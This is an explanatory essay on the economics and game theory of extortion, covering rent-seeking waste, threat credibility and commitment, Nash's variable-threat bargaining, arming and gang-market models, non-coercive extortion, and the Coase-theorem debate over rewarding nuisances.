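# How the possibility of extortion distorts incentives: acquiring the power to threaten, paying for defence, and carrying out refused threats

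## What extortion is and why it matters before any threat is made

Extortion means demanding a concession, usually money, by threatening harm that the threatener would have no reason to inflict if no concession could be won. Familiar forms are protection rackets, kidnapping for ransom, piracy and ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Economists and game theorists treat extortion as a kind of bargaining. In their account, much of the damage occurs before anyone makes a demand, and some occurs in places where nobody ever makes one.

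A shopkeeper earns $1,000 a week. A gang threatens to burn down her shop unless she hands over $100 every Friday, and she pays. The payment moves $100 from her to the gang and leaves the town with the same goods as before, so economists call it a transfer. But the gang also spends, say, $40 a week to keep two men on the street and a store of petrol and guns. The shopkeeper has put up steel shutters that cost her $20 a week over their life. Her cousin would earn $80 a week more from her own shop than from her present job, but she never opens one because the Friday payment would leave her $20 a week worse off. A grocer down the road refuses to pay, and the gang burns down the grocer's $50,000 building.

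Those losses are waste, meaning resources used up in preparing, resisting or carrying out threats, rather than money that only changes hands. The cousin's shop is included because staying out of business is a way to avoid extortion. Even without counting the fire, the waste in this invented example is $140 a week, compared with a transfer of $100.

The gang is the extortionist, and the shopkeeper is the victim whether or not she pays. The men, petrol and guns are threat capacity, the means to harm another party, even if the gang never uses them. The shutters are defensive investment, spending that reduces the harm a threat can do or the chance of receiving one.

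### Why the loss is not the money taken

The economist Gordon Tullock made the argument about theft in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted in 2008). He began with the fact that economists deplored monopolies and tariffs, yet kept finding that they did little harm: two estimates put the cost of monopoly in the United States at 0.07 and 0.01 per cent of national product. Those studies counted the monopolist's extra profit as a transfer, and so as no cost to society. Tullock replied that people spend real resources on winning transfers and on stopping them. A theft, he wrote, "is a pure transfer, and has no welfare cost" (quoted in Makovi's *The Welfare Costs of Rent-Seeking*, 2015). But the possibility of theft does have a cost, because it draws labour and materials into burglary and into locks, which largely cancel each other out.

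In *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, Tullock (2003) explained that he had kept theft in his earlier paper, though a journal referee had told him to remove it, because theft so plainly has two investors, the prospective thief and the prospective victim. He also gave the example of a firm that can drive its rivals out of business for $99 and then collect a monopoly profit of $100. The firm will do so, but its accounts will show a gain of only one dollar, and an observer who looked only at the accounts would conclude that little had happened. By the same reasoning, a protection racket that barely breaks even may be very wasteful, because the gang spends nearly as much on extorting money as it collects. *The Cost of Transfers* (Tullock, 1971) extended the argument to bargaining and war, and extortion has elements of both.

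Makovi objects to the word "waste". He argues that locksmiths do not think of their wages as wasted, that every investment is also a transfer to whoever supplies it, and that an economist who declares a loss to "society" is therefore making an unstated moral judgement. He is right that adding up one person's gain and another's loss requires such a judgement. But the shutters are still hard to justify, because the shopkeeper could have paid the same locksmith the same money for something she wanted for its own sake, leaving him as well off and her better off.

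### Trade, hard bargaining and extortion

When two people bargain, each has in mind what will happen if they fail to agree. That outcome is the disagreement point. In the sale of a house it is simply no sale: the seller keeps the house and the buyer keeps the money. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, drew the contrast that matters here. Ordinary haggling takes the status quo as its zero point and looks for gains from there, whereas in a strike, a price war or extortion the parties threaten damage. The gang's threat has put the shopkeeper's disagreement point, a burnt shop, far below where she stood before the gang arrived. (John Nash's variable-threat model of 1953, in which each party first chooses what it will do if bargaining fails, makes that choice part of the game.)

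After that point, the arithmetic of extortion looks much like that of trade. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how to prevent threats that could cause great harm, Baumann imagines that Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. If Bob pays, Alice has $11,000 and Bob has $9,000. If he refuses and she presses it, she has $9,500 and he has nothing. Any payment below $10,000 leaves both of them better off than if she pressed the button. Agreeing saves them $10,500 in total, and dividing that sum is like a buyer and a seller dividing the gains from a sale.

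We can distinguish trade, extortion and retaliation by comparing each with some default. Baumann tentatively suggests that the default is what each party would have done if it were just pursuing its own interest. Trade makes both parties better off than the default. Extortion threatens to make the victim worse off than the default unless she gives something up. Retaliation also harms the other side, but only in response to that side's harmful or uncooperative act.

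Hard bargaining falls in between. Suppose a buyer would gladly pay $19,000 for a house but swears he will walk away from any price above $16,000. He too is announcing an act against his own interest. But he can only withhold a sale, which leaves the seller no worse off than if the two had never met, whereas the gang leaves the shopkeeper worse off.

Extortion is sometimes identified by a test: an offer is extortionate if the person who receives it could wish she had visibly committed beforehand to rejecting it. The gang's offer to the shopkeeper meets this test, because the gang would have had no reason to approach her if it had known she would never pay. An ordinary offer to sell a house does not, because a buyer who had committed to rejecting it would only have gone without the house.

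The test of whether the target wishes he had rejected the terms in advance gives no clear answer in the ultimatum game, a standard two-person game in experimental economics. One player proposes a division of $10, and the other accepts or rejects it. If she rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose the responder announces that she will refuse anything under $5. Turning down $2 would cost her $2 and the proposer $8, so she is threatening a harm that does her no good in itself. Whether this is extortion depends on what rejecting her terms in advance means. If the proposer had visibly committed to offering $1 and no more, she would have done best to accept, and he would have had $9 instead of $5. He does wish he had rejected her terms in that sense, which makes her an extortionist. But if he had committed to having no dealings with her at all, he would have had nothing, and by that standard she is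 only bargaining hard. It is equally unclear whether his own offer of "one dollar or nothing" is extortion. Nobody can decide either case from the payoffs alone, without first deciding who was entitled to what.

Some laws are borderline cases too. Baumann points out that punishing people who fail to help in an emergency is technically extortion, if an egoist would by default have walked past. Most people accept such laws because the average person gains from them. Rackets, kidnapping, piracy and ransomware are clear cases of extortion on either reading of the test.

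### Why anyone believes a threat

A threat is credible if the victim has reason to believe that the threatener would carry it out. A shopkeeper may doubt that a gang would burn his shop, because doing so takes trouble, brings in the police and ends his Friday payments. Schelling distinguished such threats from statements that only report the speaker's own incentives, as when a firm says it will cut its price if a competitor does. An extortionist says he will do something he would rather not do, even after the victim has refused, so he has to convince the victim that he would do it anyway. Schelling's example is a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, and who is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

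Apparent madness is one route to credibility. Another is precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an action that one might later wish to avoid. Schelling gives the example of a house worth $20,000 to its buyer. The buyer would pay up to that sum, and a seller who knows this can hold out for it. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any price above $16,000 would then cost him more than $21,000, which exceeds the house's value to him, so the seller must take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer gains by restricting his own choices. However, the seller can look for the third party and pay a modest sum to have the bet released. And if the seller has meanwhile sworn to accept nothing under $19,000, the bargaining ends without agreement, which is called breakdown.

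Victims can use the same device. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. A pirate who knows that his victims dare not pay has less reason to land, even though the law seems cruel to them. Schelling added that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he never finds at home. Whether these measures help depends on timing. A victim who binds herself before the extortionist has committed himself may never hear from him. If she does so afterwards, or if neither knows what the other has done, the likely result is an executed threat, which the extortionist carries out after the victim refuses.

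Commitment is only part of what makes extortion workable. Baumann gives three rules of thumb about the stakes:

- The threatener should have much to gain compared with what he can lose. Alice stands to gain $1,000 and risks $500.
- The victim should have little to gain by holding out compared with what she can lose. Bob could save $1,000 by refusing, or lose a further $9,000.
- The threat should hurt the victim far more than the threatener. Alice's button does twenty times as much damage to Bob as to her.

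Bob might also have a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to use it when she uses hers, Alice risks $2,500 for the same $1,000, and the ratio of damage falls from 20 to 4.4. (On these figures Bob would lose $11,000, which is more than he has, but the ratio would still fall.) Bob therefore has reason to acquire a weapon that he hopes never to use. Baumann concedes that other people may be unable to tell such a weapon from preparation for extortion.

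### Three effects, and what would show them

Bob buys his button before Alice has said anything. Baumann thinks that much of the contest takes place at this stage, and the contrast with trade explains why. People who expect to trade want others to find them and deal with them, while people who expect extortion want to avoid both and may even prefer to hold their wealth in forms useless to an extortionist, such as knowledge instead of money.

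The possibility of extortion should then distort behaviour in three ways. Would-be extortionists acquire the power to make threats. Likely victims pay for defence or commit themselves not to pay extortionists. And when an extortionist has committed to carrying out a threat and the victim has committed to refusing, the extortionist carries out a threat that benefits nobody.

A gang's full arsenal is weak evidence for the first effect, because the gang may want the guns for use against another gang. Better evidence would be people acquiring means of harm that they would have no use for if nobody could pay them to hold back, and acquiring more as the possible payments grow. If the payments stopped and the gang kept buying petrol at the same rate, that would be evidence against the effect.

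It is hard to know whose losses to count when judging spending on defence. Shavell (1991), in *Individual precautions to prevent theft*, assumed that a potential victim minimises her expected losses plus her spending on precautions. A shopkeeper following that rule buys the $20 shutters if they save her more than $20, but they may do so by sending the gang next door, which leaves the street as a whole no better off. Refusing to pay can have the opposite effect, with the grocer losing his building while his neighbours face fewer demands that year. Baumann therefore treats general measures against extortion as a public good, which each person would like others to provide. The second effect would be supported by spending that rises with exposure to threats in particular, beyond what ordinary fire or burglary would justify, and by fewer demands, over the whole street, on people known to refuse.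 If a ban on payment left demands as frequent as before, precommitment would look much less useful than Schelling's reasoning suggests.

Carrying out a refused threat is the strangest of the three effects because, as Schelling observed, a threat that has failed no longer serves a purpose, and both sides have an interest in finding a way out of it unless the extortionist has a reputation to protect. Evidence for this effect would therefore have to show extortionists doing harm after a refusal even though it leaves them worse off, and doing more of it where both sides had committed themselves beforehand. Harm that would have benefited the extortionist anyway doesn't count, and if extortionists mostly give up when a victim refuses, the effect is small. It is also easy to overstate how often threats are carried out, because a quiet payment leaves little trace while a fire gets into the newspapers.

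Theory can show which of these effects follow from given assumptions and how large they would be, but not whether people behave as assumed. Experiments can show whether people respond when the experimenter changes one incentive at a time, though usually for small stakes. Field data can show what happened with real weapons and real money, but researchers can seldom separate the effects of extortion cleanly from those of everything else that was changing.

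## Theory: why it pays to acquire the power to harm

A weapon can earn its owner money without being fired, because other people settle with him on terms that are better for him. John Nash's 1953 variable-threat model gives a way to calculate how much he gains, which helps explain why someone might buy a weapon he has no other use for.

### How a threat changes the split

The model has two stages. In the first, each party declares what it will do if the negotiations fail, and neither can go back on its declaration. The two declarations determine the disagreement point. In the second, the parties do whatever brings them the most in total and share equally what they gain over the disagreement point. The simplest version assumes transferable payoffs, meaning that one party can pay the other in the units both use to measure their gains.

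Call the largest joint payoff S, and the two payoffs at the disagreement point d1 and d2. Player 1 ends up with

d1 + (S − d1 − d2)/2 = S/2 + (d1 − d2)/2,

and player 2 ends up with S/2 − (d1 − d2)/2. Since nobody's threat can change S, all that matters in the first stage is the difference d1 − d2. Player 1 wants it as large as possible and player 2 wants it as small as possible. They are therefore playing a zero-sum game, in which whatever one gains the other loses. Every such game has a value, v: player 1 can make sure of at least v, and player 2 can make sure that player 1 gets no more. So player 1 receives (S + v)/2 and player 2 receives (S − v)/2.

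Under this formula, a threat that would hurt both sides equally is worthless, and one that would hurt the victim much more than the threatener is worth a lot. Alice's button would destroy Bob's $10,000 and cost her $500, so v = $9,500. Under Nash's rule, she would take $4,750 from him, compared with the $1,000 she asked for in Baumann's story.

In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) illustrate the method with a game in which player 1 chooses the row and player 2 chooses the column. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

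| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the players can neither commit themselves nor pay each other, player 1 chooses Up, player 2 chooses Left, and they get 1 and 5. Now suppose they can pay each other, and she can commit to playing Down unless they agree. Up would leave her payoff 4 or 2 below his, depending on his choice, whereas Down would make their payoffs equal, so v is 0. They therefore split the largest joint payoff, 6, equally, and each gets 3. To reach this split, he pays her 2 not to play Down, which would have reduced her payoff by 1 and his by 5.

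Kohlberg and Neyman then change the game so that player 1 loses 1 if she plays Down while he plays Left. That lowers v to −1, so she gets 2.5 and he gets 3.5. An older method, combining the work of von Neumann and Morgenstern with that of Lloyd Shapley, gives her 3.5 in both versions of the game. It starts from the most each player can guarantee whatever the other does, so it lets player 1 play Up when she protects her own income and Down when she attacks his. In Nash's model she has to choose one action and accept any loss it brings her.

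In a game without commitment, she would not actually play Down, so her threat would be empty. John Harsanyi explained at the Nobel seminar, published as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), that players in what Nash called cooperative games can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. The model therefore assumes that the extortionist is credible, whereas Schelling's man on the porch needed bloodshot eyes to convince others, and it measures what the power to harm is worth to someone whom others already believe.

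In *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited* (2013), Kalai and Kalai showed that all the major solutions with variable threats, including those of Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten, give the same result in two-player games with transferable payoffs. They divide a game into a cooperative part, which gives each player S/2, and a competitive part, which transfers v/2 from one player to the other. They call this solution the coco value, justify it with a set of axioms, and extend it to players with private information.

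Kohlberg and Neyman extend the theory to any number of players. For every group of players, they calculate the largest difference that the group could force between its own total and everyone else's. A player's value is an average of these figures over all the groups she belongs to. They prove that this is the only solution that satisfies five axioms. Four are standard conditions of efficiency and consistency, such as giving nothing to a player who affects nobody and earns nothing. The fifth, "balanced threats", is new. It requires that everyone gets zero if the players have nothing to gain jointly and no group can force a difference in its favour.

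The extension matters because one person can often block many others. An earlier draft, Kohlberg and Neyman's working paper *Cooperative Strategic Games* (2017), gives the example of an official whose approval everybody needs. Everybody, including the official, gets 1 if he approves and 0 if he refuses. With only one other person he has no threat, since refusing would hurt him as much as her. With three others he can claim 1.5 of the total of 4. As the number of others grows, his share of the output approaches 25 per cent. If two officials must both approve, they can claim 42 per cent between them, but if the approval of either is enough, they can claim only 8.5 per cent.

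Punishing officials who refuse without good reason lowers these figures quickly. If the expected penalty is a fraction c of the lost output, the value of the post is multiplied by (1 − c)², so a penalty of half the lost output would reduce 25 per cent to about 6 per cent. Without such a penalty, people have good reason to compete for the post, and by Tullock's reasoning they may use up much of its value in doing so.

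### A device that nobody uses

The official's job gives him the power to threaten, but other people may have to buy it. Suppose Ruth and Sam can make 10 from a joint project if they agree and nothing if they don't. They would split the money 5 and 5. Now suppose Sam can pay k for a device that inflicts a loss of 6 on Ruth and costs him 2 to use.

If Sam owns the device and the talks fail, he ends up with −2 and she ends up with −6. The difference is 4, so if they agree, he gets (10 + 4)/2 = 7 and she gets 3. Splitting the gain from agreement equally gives the same result, since their total rises from −8 to 10 and each gains 9. Owning the device earns Sam 2 even though he never uses it.

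The return on any such device is half the difference between the harm it does and the cost of using it. Another 2 of harm to Ruth would therefore be worth another 1 to Sam, even if he had no quarrel with her. The size of the project doesn't limit what he can get. With a device that did 20 of harm, Sam would get 14, and Ruth would hand over everything the project brought in plus 4 more. If there were no project, Sam could still get 2 from her by threatening to use the original device, which would be extortion in its simplest form.

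Ruth can buy the same device. If both own one, each can do to the other whatever the other can do in return, v is 0 again, and they are back to 5 each, less the price. Sam's payoff comes first:

| | Ruth does not buy | Ruth buys |
|---|---|---|
| Sam does not buy | 5, 5 | 3, 7 − k |
| Sam buys | 7 − k, 3 | 5 − k, 5 − k |

Whatever Ruth does, buying raises Sam's share by 2 before he has paid for the device. For any k below 2, then, buying is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the other party does, and the same holds for Ruth. Both buy, and 2k is wasted. At a price of 1.5 each of them ends with 3.5 instead of 5, and 3 of the 10 has gone on two machines that cancel out. They would both be better off with an agreement not to buy, but either could then gain 0.5 by breaking it. (Ruth might also consider a shield, a choice that belongs with the theory of defence.)

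The waste disappears if the device costs more than 2, because nobody would buy it. The waste also shrinks if threats are hard to believe. If Ruth thinks there is only an even chance that Sam would use the device, the expected difference at the disagreement point falls from 4 to 2, and the device is worth only 1 to him. But then Sam has a reason to spend money on making his threat believable, for instance by harming somebody else first.

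### Whether easier settlement encourages arming

Nobody gets hurt in that example, because Ruth and Sam can see each other's devices and always reach agreement. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) presents a model in which each side arms in secret, and examines whether peace talks, by making settlement easier, also make arming more attractive.

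Two sides dispute how to divide a pie. Each secretly decides whether to pay for arms, and then both state their demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, the two sides settle. If not, they fight a war that destroys part of the pie. A strong side usually beats a weak one, and evenly matched sides are equally likely to win.

Suppose the pie is 100, war destroys 20 of it, a strong side beats a weak one nine times in ten, and arms cost 16. In the best equilibrium without talks (an equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which neither side would gain by changing its own behaviour alone), each side arms with a probability of 60 per cent. A strong side demands 72 from a weak one, which is what it would expect from fighting, and the weak side gives way and takes 28. Two weak sides take 50 each. War breaks out only when both are strong, which happens 36 per cent of the time. Only the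 risk of meeting another strong side keeps the probability of arming down to 60 per cent.

Suppose the two sides can talk before they state their demands, and tell each other whether they are armed. In the equilibria where talks help, they tell the truth, and two armed sides sometimes agree to split the pie equally instead of fighting. If they manage this one time in ten, arming becomes less dangerous, and on these numbers the probability that each side arms rises to two thirds. Both sides are then armed in 44 per cent of disputes, and war breaks out in 40 per cent, up from 36 per cent without talks. After the costs of war and arms, the two sides together keep about 71 of the 100, down from 74.

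Meirowitz and colleagues prove that this effect has the same direction for other numbers too, as long as arms are neither too cheap nor too expensive, war is not too destructive and strength is a big enough advantage. Any talks that make peace more likely at a given level of arms then lead to more arming, more war and lower welfare overall.

Whether peacemaking encourages arming depends on whether the strong capture the benefit of easier settlement. The paper also considers a mediator who hears each side in private and then proposes a settlement. She sometimes keeps a strong side from learning that its opponent is weak, and so persuades it to accept less. She also has to minimise what a weak side gains by pretending to be strong. Since a side that gains little by pretending to be strong also gains little by becoming strong, this kind of mediation reduces arming as well as war, even though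 the mediator is trying only to settle the current dispute.

Applying this to extortion requires some caution because a strong side in the model would fight a weak one for its own gain. It expects 72 from fighting and would get only 50 from an equal split, so its demand isn't extortion as defined here. The reasoning still applies where a refusal would leave the extortionist worse off. A go-between who helps a kidnapper and a family settle quickly removes one of the risks that discourage kidnapping, just as talks remove a risk for the strong side in the model.

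Secrecy also rules out deterrence in this model, because arms can't deter someone who doesn't know about them. But war is still possible when countries arm in full view of each other. Jackson and Morelli (2007) studied this case in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, and found that when the costs of war are moderate, some countries arm to attack, some to deter and some hardly arm at all, and war has a positive probability in every period.

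### Leaving production for extortion

Ruth and Sam keep their project going, but other people may stop producing altogether and live off those who still do. *The Market for Extortions* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2001) analyses the returns to that choice in a model of gangs that compete for firms.

A gang's visit to a firm immediately causes some damage, such as broken equipment and lost business. The gang could then also steal, but it offers to refrain and to keep other gangs away in the future in exchange for a payment. The firm will pay at most the value of what the gang could steal now plus the harm it expects from other gangs later, so the price of protection rises with the number and brutality of the gang's competitors. Each gang's capacity to threaten is therefore more profitable when other gangs have it too, unlike Sam's device, which was worth 2 to him whether or not Ruth had one.

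Crowding has the opposite effect, because more gangs leave fewer firms without a protector. Mehlum and colleagues derive a formula for a gang's expected profit that includes both effects. Suppose that a gang could steal 10, that its arrival does damage of 30, and that the future counts for as much as the present. A gang that is almost alone expects to make 20. Expected profit rises to about 25 with one gang for every two firms, then falls to 20 with two gangs for every firm and 15 with three. On these assumptions, profits rise at first whenever the damage is greater than the theft. If gangs stole but broke nothing, each new gang would lower the others' profits from the start.

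The basic model takes the numbers of firms and gangs as given. Suppose instead that people can change trades, and that honest work would bring a gang's members 22 over the same period. In a town without gangs, extortion would bring in only 20, so nobody takes it up. But once there is a gang for every four firms, extortion brings in more than 23, and people leave their jobs for it until there are about eight gangs for every five firms. With the same wages, a town can therefore stay free of gangs or fill up with them, depending on how many it starts with. Gangs also reduce what firms can keep, which makes running a firm less attractive.

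The waste in such a town consists of the damage the gangs do when they arrive and everything the recruits would have produced in their old jobs. The lost production will not appear in any police report.

A gang can avoid the first kind of waste if firms know its reputation, because it can then demand extra money for not doing the damage. Mehlum and colleagues describe small Russian gangs that gained a reputation faster by operating under the name of a well-known group. Such reputations may make an extortion market look more peaceful, but they also make it more profitable to join, so a fall in violence doesn't necessarily mean a fall in waste.

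### Extortion by offering money

Guns, buttons and permits all do harm directly. Two papers by María Alejandra Ramírez and several co-authors show that an extortionist may need nothing more than some cash and a binding contract. Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues (2023), in *Game Manipulators*, begin with this game between Row, whose payoff comes first, and Column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
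| Top | 4, 14 | 9, 13 |
| Bottom | 5, 6 | 10, 10 |

Bottom is better for Row whatever Column does. Column's best reply to Bottom is Right, which gives each player 10. An outsider now makes a binding offer to give Row 2 whenever Row plays Top, unless Row gives the outsider 3.

The outsider's promise of money works as a threat. If Row refuses to pay the outsider 3, the promised 2 makes Top better for him whatever Column does, because he gets 6 instead of 5 if she plays Left and 11 instead of 10 if she plays Right. Column can work this out, so she plays Left, her best reply to Top, and Row finishes with 6, including the promised 2. If Row pays the 3, he still prefers Bottom, Column still plays Right, and he finishes with 7 after the payment. A player who reasons this far ahead will pay, and the outsider collects 3 without changing the game.

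Column could make the same offer herself. She would get 13 if Row paid and 12 if he declined, both better than the original 10. Her offer is therefore not extortion under the definition, since she would be willing to subsidise Top even if Row could never pay her. The outsider's offer does meet the definition, because the outsider would gain nothing from paying Row the 2.

Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025), in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*, work out the general conditions. They call such extortion non-coercive because the extortionist threatens to give a reward, not a punishment. Their example is a game called Concord, in which the players have no conflict of interest:

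| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 4 | 8, 6 |
| Bottom | 6, 8 | 10, 10 |

Both players do best at Bottom and Right. The outsider demands 2 from Row and threatens, if Row refuses, to give Column 3 whenever she plays Left. Column would then get 11 from Left and only 10 from Right, so she would switch to Left, and Row's payoff would fall from 10 to 6. If Row pays, he keeps 8. The outsider could demand any amount below 4, and needs to promise Column only a little more than 2.

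The scheme works if the game has a single predictable outcome both with and without the promised reward, and if the victim would lose more from the reward than from the fee. Ramírez and colleagues classify games with two players and two choices each by how the players rank the outcomes, and calculate that 56.25 per cent of these types are open to the scheme. In these games at least one player gets her best possible result in equilibrium, and so has something to lose. When the reward would go to the victim himself, as in the 2023 example, the share is about 17 per cent. These shares do not measure how common such situations are in life, because real situations are not drawn at random from the types of game.

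To make his threat in Concord, the outsider needs 3 in cash, which he gets back if Row pays, and some way of binding himself. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that makes payments automatically, could bind him. In terms of Ruth and Sam's problem, the price k has fallen almost to zero, so it no longer deters people from acquiring the means to do harm.

How much the outsider can extract depends on who makes the last binding offer. He can do harm of 4 at a cost of just over 2. Under Nash's rule, which splits the difference, this threat would be worth about 1 to him if we treat Column as a bystander. In the two papers he can take nearly all of the 4 because Row can only accept or decline. In the 2023 paper Row can also reply with a contract of his own, which commits him to decline the outsider's offer and pay Column 2 if she plays Right. Row then ends up with 9 and Column with 15, and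 the outsider loses the 2 he promised. An outsider who foresees this will leave Row alone.

The outsider also needs a victim who thinks ahead. When Ramírez and colleagues simulated players who learn by trial and error, giving more weight to choices that have worked well, Row learned to decline the offer. Declining and then playing Top did better on average across Column's possible choices, though it left him with 6 instead of 7 once she had adapted. The outsider lost 2 by making the offer. These were simple learning rules in one game, so the result is weak evidence about people or more capable software, but it suggests that a victim's lack of foresight can make extortion unprofitable.

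Economists have often recommended binding payments as a way to get people to cooperate, but such payments can cause problems besides extortion. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) studies games in which one player knows the facts and advises another who has to act. Letting the players commit to payments can destroy an efficient equilibrium. If both commit simultaneously, they may also end up in an equilibrium worse than any in the original game.

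### Whether a bargaining rule has to reward threats

Sam gets 7 because he and Ruth equally divide their gains over a disagreement point that he was free to make worse. They could follow another rule. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post in a series on bargaining theory, starts from the coco value and notes that each side then tries to maximise its own payoff minus its opponent's. Someone who dislikes the result cannot simply add a rule against threats, because Kohlberg and Neyman's axioms allow only one solution, and any other must violate at least one of them.

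The ROSE value is a later proposal from the same discussion. Its most important property is that adding buttons that only destroy other players' payoffs changes nobody's payoff, however powerful the buttons are and however unevenly they are distributed. Sam's device is such a button, except that pressing it also costs him 2. Under the ROSE value, he and Ruth would therefore still split the 10 equally, so Sam would gain nothing from the device and lose what he paid for it.

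Under such a rule, Ruth has to refuse any split that gives Sam a premium for the device, even though she would have 3 if she gave in and may end up with −6 if she refuses. Sam has to expect her refusal and settle for 5. If he has instead bound himself to demand 7 and she has bound herself to refuse it, he uses the device and finishes at −2 while she finishes at −6, a combined 18 less than if they had agreed. Following the rule is a form of precommitment for Ruth, with the usual danger that Sam has committed himself first.

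The rule could still discourage Sam if only some people followed it. Suppose he must commit to demanding 7 before he knows whom he will face. He gains 2 from everyone who gives in and loses 7 on everyone who refuses. If more than two in nine refuse, he loses money on average, even if the device is free. If the device costs 1, he loses money on average when more than one in nine refuse. But those who refuse bear the loss for everyone else, as the grocer did.

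The ROSE value also has technical problems. It remains open to some threats that are conditional on what the other side does, and in its general form it can give several answers to the same problem, so two people who sincerely follow it can still disagree about which answer to use. A more practical problem is that destruction is hard to tell from an ordinary refusal to sell. Suppose a baker has already baked a loaf that he cannot use himself, and can either hand it to a customer or throw it away. Throwing it away does him no good, so the ROSE value treats it like pressing a button, and the customer owes him about a cent, which is too little to live on. If the two of them bargain before he buys the flour, though, he has a good reason not to bake, and the price has to cover his costs and give him a share of the gain. They therefore have to agree on the moment from which they measure harm, and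 the baker will want an earlier moment than the customer.

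## Theory: whether free bargaining rewards people for creating nuisances

The baker and his customer disagreed about the moment from which to measure harm. In many disputes the law sets a starting point by defining who may do what before anyone bargains. The economist Ronald Coase argued in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) that if bargaining costs nothing, resources will go to their most valuable use whoever holds the legal right. This claim, known as the Coase theorem, seems to imply that a legal right to annoy one's neighbours wastes no resources. Critics soon replied that such a right would reward people for creating nuisances.

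### The rancher and the farmer

Coase's example is cattle that stray onto a neighbour's crops. Suppose one more steer would earn a rancher $30 a year and trample $50 worth of a farmer's wheat. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, he won't keep the steer, because it would cost him more than it earns. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer can offer him between $30 and $50 a year to do without it, and he accepts, so the outcome is the same under both rules. If the steer earned $70 instead, he would keep it under both rules, because he could pay for the wheat and still profit, and the farmer would not pay more than $50 to stop him.

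Who pays whom still depends on the law. If the farmer and the rancher split the gain from their agreement equally, the farmer pays $40 a year when the rancher has the right to let his cattle stray, and nothing when the rancher has no such right.

Coase thought of the harm as reciprocal, because the cattle hurt the farmer but keeping them out hurts the rancher. He saw the economic problem as avoiding the greater harm. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, suggests that this may be the most controversial idea in Coase's paper. It leaves no obvious place for asking who is imposing on whom. The rancher is not an extortionist, though, because he would keep the cattle even if nobody could pay him to give them up.

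People do seem able to strike bargains of this kind. Medema and Zerbe (1998), in *The Coase Theorem*, review well over 500 laboratory negotiations in which one person had the right to choose the outcome, for example $5 for himself and nothing for the other person, or $4 each. The groups reached the outcome with the largest total 92 per cent of the time. But the experimenters had fixed the list of outcomes, so nobody could add a harmful one to be paid for not choosing it.

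### A business in being annoying

Stanislaw Wellisz raised the possibility in 1964 that free bargaining rewards people for creating nuisances. He wrote that Coase's analysis "opens up magnificent business prospects", since any activity could become profitable if it annoyed somebody enough. In 1970 Jerome Rothenberg predicted an industry selling protection against harmful effects.

Suppose Carl owns a stony plot on the other side of the farm. Keeping a steer there would lose him $10 a year and do $50 of damage to the wheat, so he would never keep one for its own sake. But if the law doesn't make him liable for the damage, he can threaten to keep one. Under an equal split, the farmer pays him half the difference between the damage and Carl's loss, or $20 a year, just as Ruth paid for Sam's device. Carl then keeps no steer, and the wheat is unharmed. If Carl only had to state the threat, the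 theorem would be right about efficiency, because the $20 is a transfer.

Making cattle owners liable would end this threat but create another. Donald Shoup pointed out in 1971 that people could then threaten to "come to the harm". Carl might propose to build a greenhouse beside the ranch that would lose him $10 a year even after the rancher paid him $50 a year for broken glass. The rancher, now in the farmer's position, would pay the same $20 to keep Carl away.

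Mumey's version of the objection, also from 1971, involves a firm that already pollutes rather than a newcomer. The firm can threaten to pollute more, and so collect a larger payment for cutting back. Medema and Zerbe connect this with the problem of the baseline, the level from which the parties measure any reduction. A polluter who expects payment for reductions has reason to raise his emissions just before the parties fix the baseline. This works only because the victim has imperfect information and cannot be sure how much the polluter would have emitted anyway. Jaffe replied in 1975 that a polluter would not want to spend money on a threat he wasn't going to carry out, and that his mere ability to do harm would get him a better offer.

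### What it costs to be believed

Whether Jaffe is right depends on what it takes to convince the victim. The farmer has good reason to doubt Carl, since Carl would lose money on the steer. Suppose only a cattle pen would convince the farmer, a pen costs $12 a year, and Carl has no other use for it.

| | Farmer pays Carl | Carl's net gain | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farmer takes Carl's word | $20 | $20 | $0 |
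| Carl builds the pen first | $20 | $8 | $12 |
| The farmer pays before Carl builds | $14 | $14 | $0 |
| The pen would cost $25 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In the second case the land is in its best use, as Coase predicted, but Carl spends $12 a year on a pen that holds no cattle. The third case illustrates Jaffe's reply. Building the pen would earn Carl $8 and cost the farmer $20, so both are better off if the farmer pays Carl an amount between those sums not to build it. The midpoint is $14. In the last case the pen costs more than the threat would bring in, so Carl leaves the farmer alone. The efficiency claim fails only when a threat requires real spending, the spending is profitable for Carl, and he spends the money before he and the farmer reach a deal.

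The third case is unstable, so the exception is less narrow than it may sound. A farmer who pays $14 to anyone who could build a pen will hear from many people who would never have built one. He will soon insist on seeing the pen before he pays, which puts him back in the second case.

Donald Regan argued in 1972 that people must occasionally carry out their threats to be believed. Carl might keep a steer on his plot for a year, instead of building a pen, to show that he means it. That would cost him $10 and the farmer $50, a waste of $60 for the sake of later payments of $20 a year.

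Critics and defenders of the theorem agreed, according to Medema, that extortion makes the outcome inefficient only if it uses up resources, but they disagreed about whether it must. Harold Demsetz in 1971, and Daly and Giertz in 1975, held that extortion need not use any resources when transaction costs are zero (the first row of the table). Shoup thought that pursuing such payments inevitably uses resources (the second row). The argument continued in the *American Economic Review* in 1978, when Demsetz published a reply on extortion and Daly and Giertz answered a comment by Bromley.

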